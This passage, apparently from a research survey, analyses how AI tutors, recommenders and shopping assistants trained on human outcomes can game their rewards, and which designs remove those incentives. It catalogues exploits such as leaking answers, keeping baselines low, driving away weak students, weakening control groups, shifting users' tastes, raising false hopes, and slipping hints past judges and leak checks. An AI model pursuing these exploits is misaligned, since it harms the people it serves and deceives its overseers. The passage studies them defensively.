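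Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give both sets of values equal weight, because he now thinks the later ones worthless. By the same argument, his older self should favour security. The younger and older man each have a reason to act on their own values, but an AI that serves him for all twenty years has to deal with both, and this argument doesn't give it a neutral way to decide whether the change is an improvement.

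Paul's work suggests that people may also be unable to judge a change in advance. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have known without it and also changes their core preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). Becoming a parent is the standard example. Paul (2019) illustrates the problem with an invitation from Dracula, since nobody can know what being a vampire is like before becoming one. If Paul is right, a person can agree to a transformation without fully understanding it.

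Critics reply that other people's experience can be enough to justify a choice. If everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, looking is reasonable even if nobody can describe what is inside. That seems right for many choices, but other people's recommendations are less helpful when the experience changes the standard by which they judge it. For example, everyone who became a conspiracy theorist in the way Bob does would also recommend it.

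Pettigrew proposes that people facing such choices combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose Bob's present view has weight w and his altered view has weight 1 − w. One push is then worth −100w + 100(1 − w), and doing nothing is worth 10w − 100(1 − w). Doing nothing is better only if w is above about 0.65, so the answer depends on a weight that someone has to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this approach treats a person's future selves like other people and assumes the different selves' ratings are comparable.

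### Preferences about preferences

Some people want to change. The philosopher Agnes Callard has written about *aspiration*, in which people work toward values they do not yet fully hold. Carroll and colleagues place Callard with Paul among those who doubt that a decision to change oneself can have a rational basis. An aspiring runner may hate every run at first but want to become someone who enjoys running, whereas Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. The ratings in the table do not reflect this difference.

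Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that recommenders should take into account people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. People also care how their preferences change, and usually prefer learning from experience to being manipulated. Ashton and Franklin therefore think that penalising unnatural shifts is insufficient, as is using rewards that ignore effects through chosen causal routes, because neither approach separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

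They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent before showing it, as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. It could also tell users which preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for musicals from the 1970s, so that they can correct any errors.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could get around this by changing people's meta-preferences first. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but how hard they are to change is an open question. Asking for consent before each recommendation could also miss a gradual change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how small steps such as a coffee or a dinner, none of them transformative, can lead to a loving relationship that neither person could have imagined. Similarly, a user might approve every recommendation without approving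 of how the recommendations together were changing them.

Carroll and colleagues say that their model could include these wishes explicitly if the reward functions also rated changes from one cognitive state to another. But Bob might object to his conversion beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, so the designer would still have to decide which rating counts. Asking people in advance leaves the decision to their earlier selves, who may not understand the change.

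### Are skills easier?

Skill gain avoids much of this difficulty. A student's ability to add fractions can improve without changing what the student values, so the ability can be part of s while θ stays fixed. The student whose score rose from 0.40 to 0.70 will probably consider the higher score better both before and after the gain.

Changes in factual beliefs can be almost as easy to judge if someone knows the truth. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to treat a change in belief alone as a change in what a person values. They mention the option of judging each step by how the person would rate it with correct beliefs. This might settle Bob's case. If he enjoys conspiracy theories only because he thinks they are true, his rating of 100 would disappear. It wouldn't settle Derek's, since he may know all the facts about a poet's life and still value it differently before and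 after he changes.

Preferences are harder to judge because it is often unclear whether a person has changed or only discovered what they already wanted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that if the person is only learning about an underlying preference, an AI can aim for that preference. If their values really change, someone has to decide which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that for moral preferences, that decision requires knowing why they changed. A shift in someone's answers may come from better reasoning, which an AI should follow, or from random variation, which it should ignore.

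Gains in skill become hard to judge in the same way when learning changes what the learner values. Many universities aim to transform their students, not only inform them. Someone who studies music may lose interest in songs they used to love. A tutor can also raise a child's mathematics score through constant drilling and leave the child hating the subject. The gain in skill is real, but a mathematics test won't measure the change in attitude.

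A child who doesn't want to practise is in the same position as the reluctant runner, and a rule that required every version of the child to agree might forbid the lesson. Schools routinely overrule such children, often on the grounds that they will be grateful as adults. This amounts to using the final reward, and it has the same weakness, because the school helps to form the adult whose approval it expects.

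## Which designs remove which incentives, and at what cost?

After deciding which changes in a person to reward, a designer still has to stop the system from earning the reward in other ways. Better tests prevent some of these with fairly little extra work. Preventing the others requires a control group or a different kind of reward, both of which take more work and are easier to get wrong.

### Better tests

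The simplest remedy is to measure the baseline before the system does anything, as Macina and colleagues did. This is enough for a simulated student that starts every conversation afresh. But when a real student returns each week, only the first baseline comes before any tutoring. If the company measures a new baseline every week, the tutor can earn reward again by reteaching what the student has forgotten.

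The company can prevent this by keeping the first baseline for the whole course and subtracting every loss in full. But the total then depends only on the last test, which doesn't show which lessons helped. The tutor also has little reason to teach well early in the course if students will forget the material before the end.

The assessor should be separate from the teacher. In New York, score manipulation disappeared once teachers from other schools marked the exams. AI tutors are usually assessed by language models, and a tutor can learn what a particular model misses. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore used Alibaba's Qwen to judge conversations during training and Google's Gemma for the final evaluation. In training, they collected four verdicts on each conversation and accepted it only if all four were favourable. This catches more leaks than a single verdict would, but it also rejects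 more good lessons. If each verdict wrongly rejects 5% of good lessons and the errors are independent, four verdicts reject about 19%. Verdicts from one model probably share many errors, so the extra verdicts reject fewer good lessons than independent ones would, but also catch fewer leaks.

The measured gain depends heavily on the test problem. The largest tutor that Macina and colleagues trained raised the student's score by 0.46 on the problem it had taught, but by only 0.29 on a variant. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.41 and 0.21. A company that tested only the taught problem would report a gain roughly one and a half to two times as large. Unseen problems do not by themselves stop a tutor from giving answers away, since doing so may not lower its reward. They must also be as hard as the originals, so the researchers rejected variants that the student found much easier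 or harder. For essay writing or therapy, it is less clear what an equivalent problem would be.

A delayed test removes the advantage of cramming, but it is hard to use in training. The simulated students in these experiments can't forget, so waiting a week would make no difference to their scores. Real students forget, but each round of training then has to wait for the delayed test. A run of 200 updates with a one-week wait before each would take almost four years. A company could collect new conversations while it waits, but the test results would then reflect an outdated version of the tutor. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models for users' well-being, notes that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and that these are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

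It is more practical to finish a few versions of a tutor and give their students delayed tests before release. This can stop a company from releasing a tutor that crams, although training still rewards cramming. Following people for longer also matters outside education. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattery from AI can have small but lasting effects on ordinary users, and calls for more experiments that track people over time.

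### Comparing with a control group

Even a delayed test on new problems doesn't show what would have happened without the tutor. In an invented example, a company randomly assigns students either to an AI tutor or to ordinary homework, and both groups start at 0.40. The taught students score 0.70 right after the course. A month later, on problems that neither group has seen, they score 0.58 and the control group scores 0.50. The lasting effect of the tutor is

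0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08.

Using only the first two tests, the company would have reported a gain of 0.30. A month later, 0.12 of that gain was gone, because the students had forgotten some of the material or because the first test resembled the lessons. Another 0.10 would have come without the tutor, through ordinary homework or because some students had a bad day when they took the baseline test.

The baseline doesn't appear in the calculation, so the tutor gains nothing by keeping it low. Regression to the mean also cancels out. If the tutor picks students who have just had a bad test, both groups will show the same spurious rise, provided the company assigns students to groups after the tutor has picked them. But a control group doesn't correct for leaked test questions, because only the taught students benefit from them, so the company also needs questions that the tutor could not have known.

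However, if the tutor can't influence which students it gets, the control group doesn't affect what the tutor learns, because subtracting the same 0.50 from every taught student's score leaves the ranking of teaching methods unchanged. The company can still use the comparison to judge whether the tutor is worth using.

Using a control group also creates a new incentive if the same system serves both groups, because the system can raise its measured effect by making the control group do worse. Suppose the app also sets the control group's homework, and the exercises are so poor that this group scores 0.45 instead of 0.50. The tutor's measured effect rises from 0.08 to 0.13, although the taught students have learned nothing more. To prevent this, the company can give the control group a fixed set of exercises that training never changes, and check that these students do as well as similar students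 elsewhere. Taught students may also help their friends in the control group, which would make the tutor look less effective than it is. Assigning whole schools instead of individual students reduces this problem, but it takes many more students for an equally precise result.

A trial with a control group needs many students to estimate the effect precisely. Even with 100 students in each group and a standard deviation of 0.20 in their scores, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of 0.08 runs from about 0.02 to 0.14. Half of the students also go without a tutor that might help them, and the company can't offer it to them until they have taken the delayed test.

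### Students who miss the delayed test

Delaying the test by a month gives students time to drop out before taking it. Suppose 100 students had the tutor, and the 20 weakest, who would have averaged 0.38, drop out. The other 80 average 0.63, so the tutor's effect appears to be 0.13 instead of 0.08. A tutor rewarded on this figure would get a higher reward by discouraging weak students from staying.

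Medical researchers usually deal with this by counting everyone they assigned to a group, but the company still has to decide what score to give the missing students. If the missing students could have scored anything from 0 to 1, the effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.20. Giving them all 0 removes the incentive to drive students away, but it rewards the tutor for keeping students attached to the app, even if they learn little. Giving them their baseline scores is milder, but the tutor would then gain by losing anyone likely to finish below their baseline.

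It is better if fewer students miss the test, so the company could pay students in both groups to take it. Somebody other than the tutor should send the reminders, because the tutor could remind only the students who had done well.

### Drawing the routes to a reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for such problems before training begins. The designer draws a *causal influence diagram*, with a node for the system's decision, one for its reward and one for each other factor that matters. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system that makes a single decision can have an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward.

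In the diagram for a tutor, the decision is what to write. Arrows run from the tutor's messages to the student's skill, then to the post-test score, and then to the reward. Another path runs from the messages to the score through a worked solution in the conversation. If the tutor also gives the first quiz, its messages can affect the baseline, which has its own arrow to the reward. The messages also have an arrow to the student's enjoyment of mathematics, but no arrow runs from enjoyment to the reward.

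Several remedies remove a causal link. If the company measures the baseline before the tutor writes anything, the tutor's messages can't affect it. Hiding those messages during the test prevents a solution in them from raising the score, unless the student has copied it down. The tutor can still raise the score by improving the student's skill, as it should. It has no incentive to improve or damage the student's enjoyment, though it may still damage it by accident. A delayed test could change this, because students who hate the lessons may not come back to take it, and enjoyment would then affect the reward.

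Everitt and colleagues define the incentive by imagining that the system could choose its effect on one thing separately from its other effects. The system has an incentive to control that thing if, under every optimal policy, this choice could change the expected reward. For the tutor, the imagined choice would keep the conversation the same but give the student the skill they would have had after a different conversation.

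Everitt and colleagues' main example of influence on people is a recommender that might stir up strong emotions because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. Changed opinions then have no effect on the reward. The model must not include the effects of earlier posts, so the designer might train it to predict how each post would do if offered alone. But the recommender also stops responding when users change their minds for their own reasons. Updating the model would fix that but restore some of the incentive to influence users.

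The diagram shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are. To draw it, the designer has to know what affects what. If a single node called "the student" covers both skill and dependence on the tutor, the diagram can't distinguish an incentive to teach from an incentive to make the student dependent.

### Giving no credit for a chosen route

Recommendations really do change people's tastes, so a designer can't always remove the effect itself. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead remove the credit for it. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Someone's political beliefs may be an example. In training, the system gets the reward that its action would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would have under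 some default action. If a is the action, ā the default and Z the delicate part,

reward for a = U(a, Z as it would be under ā),

where U is the ordinary reward.

In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10. The new objective calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent has no incentive to push them and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It also has no incentive to pull the person out.

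For a recommender, the default could be a policy the designer trusts, a rule for how tastes usually develop, or the user's initial tastes. Choosing a default is like choosing a "safe shift", except that the system isn't penalized for departing from it. Farquhar and colleagues tested all three defaults in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. All three defaults slowed the drift in users' interests, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping also slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

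None of the defaults stopped the drift, since even random recommendations caused some. The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove. If the posts someone finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them, a recommender will radicalise them even without an incentive to. The method also requires some way to observe people's beliefs. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure the effects the method relies on, so the designer has to simulate them. Deciding what counts as delicate is also an ethical choice.

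The method has a problem when the aim is to change the person. Suppose a student would score 0.40 without help. A good lesson raises the score to 0.55 by improving the student's skill, while giving the student the answer raises it to 0.95 without changing their skill.

| What the reward ignores | Good lesson | Answer handover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Changes in the student's skill | 0.40 | 0.95 |
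| The solution in the conversation | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Treating the student's skill as delicate would make the problem worse, because the tutor could then earn a reward only by giving away the answer. The designer instead has to withhold credit for the solution on the screen, which is possible because that solution is separate from the student's skill.

Persuasion is harder, since sound evidence and invented evidence both work by changing the listener's belief. The designer would have to estimate what the listener would have believed without the false claims. With a simulated listener, a researcher could delete those claims from the conversation and ask for its belief again, much as Macina and colleagues hide the tutor's messages. Nobody can do that with a person who has already heard them. Even if the designer could isolate the effect of false claims, this would not distinguish welcome changes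 from unwelcome ones. Ashton and Franklin raised the same objection to ignoring chosen routes.

### Rating advice after its outcome

A shopping assistant can please a customer by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. The customer gives a high rating at the end of the conversation and only later finds out that the claim was false. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to remove this incentive with *hindsight simulation*. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome. The simulation can leave out what the assistant told the customer, so that the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by raising the customer's hopes.

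Liang and colleagues trained small versions of Meta's Llama as shop assistants. Only the assistant could see the features of the three products on offer. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. When the ratings came right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' purchases fell. Both rose when the ratings came after the simulated outcomes.

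They then tested the assistants on 200 people who were told what to look for, such as 8K resolution. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. "True utility" is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
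|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings barely distinguished the two assistants, although one left people much worse off. However, the assistants' replies were written in advance, and it was easy to tell whether a product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues expect more complicated situations to need simulations that adapt to each case. Training can also exploit a simulator's errors. If the simulator overestimates the benefits of one kind of product, the assistant will get more reward for recommending that product, even though nothing it says can cause the overestimate.

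The assistant also could not change what people wanted, because the researchers had assigned the requirements. Rating in hindsight helps when the outcome shows people that they were misled. But if an assistant has changed someone's standards, they may be just as satisfied afterwards, so rating the outcome would reward the change.

Some 2026 work also uses simulated people to provide rewards, though it mostly simulates their immediate reactions. *StudentSim* (2026) rewarded a chess tutor for the quality of the move that a specially trained simulated student chose after reading its guidance. Competitive players rated this tutor's guidance above that of a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and one trained without reinforcement learning, but their ratings did not measure what anyone learned. A tutor could also earn the same reward by naming the best move, unless another part of the training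 forbids it.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on simulated user reactions, which change when the researchers alter the user's history. In a ten-turn simulation, the trained recommender earned more reward than the alternatives, but the reward came from the same simulator it was trained on. The paper calls the simulator a useful proxy and "not an oracle". A company could use such a simulator to predict how a recommender would change its users, but a recommender trained on it over many turns could also learn to change them.

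### Penalties and hard conditions

Some exploits still earn a higher reward however carefully the designer measures the outcome, so the designer has to reduce the reward when the behaviour itself occurs. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward. A hard condition replaces the reward with a fixed low value, whatever the student scored.

The difference matters when the judge misses some violations. In the earlier example, where the judge catches 60% of handovers, telling the answer on a hard problem still earned more than good teaching, even with a penalty of 1. If a hard condition sets the total reward for a detected handover to −1, and an undetected one still earns 0.95, telling earns 0.4 × 0.95 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.22 on average. The hard condition also helps when all the conversations in a comparison break the rule. With a penalty, training still favours the one with the highest student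 score, which may be the one that leaked the most. With a hard condition, they all earn the same, so training favours none of them, but the model also learns nothing from that problem.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried both a penalty and a hard condition, and neither was clearly better. With a penalty of 1.5, the student improved by 21.2 percentage points and the tutor handed over the solution in 5.4% of conversations. With a hard condition, the figures were 12.6 points and 5.3%. When the tutor could plan privately before replying, they were 17.0 points and 7.4% with the penalty, and 20.5 points and 6.9% with the hard condition. A tutor can also be too strict. Google's LearnLM 2.0 gave away only 0.9% of solutions, but the student improved by just 4.3 points, perhaps because the model withheld help from students who needed it.

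Hard conditions worked better for Macina and colleagues, who could use the same setting for tutors of every size. Their test had already removed most of the benefit of telling students the answer, so the conditions did not have to outweigh it. This suggests correcting the measurement before adding rules about how the tutor behaves.

For persuasion, Wei and colleagues' stated goal is to move the listener as far as possible while always keeping good conduct above a minimum. But they trained with a penalty of 0.3 per forbidden strategy, which doesn't guarantee any minimum. A juror who starts at 0.1 can move by at most 0.9, so a penalty of 0.9 would cancel any possible gain from a strategy that the judge detected. It would also cancel the reward for an honest speech that the judge mistakenly flagged.

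A designer can also enforce a condition outside the reward. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) puts a check between the tutor and the student. The check releases only as much of the solution as the student is currently allowed to see, blocks the message if the result is uncertain, and keeps a reviewable record. It works however the developer trained the tutor, but it stops only the leaks it detects. A tutor trained with the check in place may learn to give hints that get past it.

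| Exploit | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the baseline low | An independent retest gives higher scores | Measure before the system acts |
| Answer handover | The gain shrinks on new problems without help | Unseen, unaided test, plus a penalty or hard condition |
| Cramming | Scores fall sharply within weeks | Delayed test |
| Earning the same gain repeatedly | Session gains add up to more than the gain over the course | One baseline for the whole course, with losses counted |
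| Picking students who would improve anyway | Similar students without the tutor improve as much | Random control group |
| Neglecting the control group | It does worse than similar students elsewhere | Fixed lessons from a separate system |
| Driving away weak students | Those who miss the last test had low scores | Follow up everyone, with reminders from someone else |
| Inventing evidence | Claims fail a fact-check | Penalty for each false claim, or a hard condition |
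| Changing tastes to get more clicks | Tastes drift further than with a comparison feed | No credit for clicks gained through changed tastes |
| Raising false hopes | Ratings drop once people know the outcome | Ratings after a real or simulated outcome |
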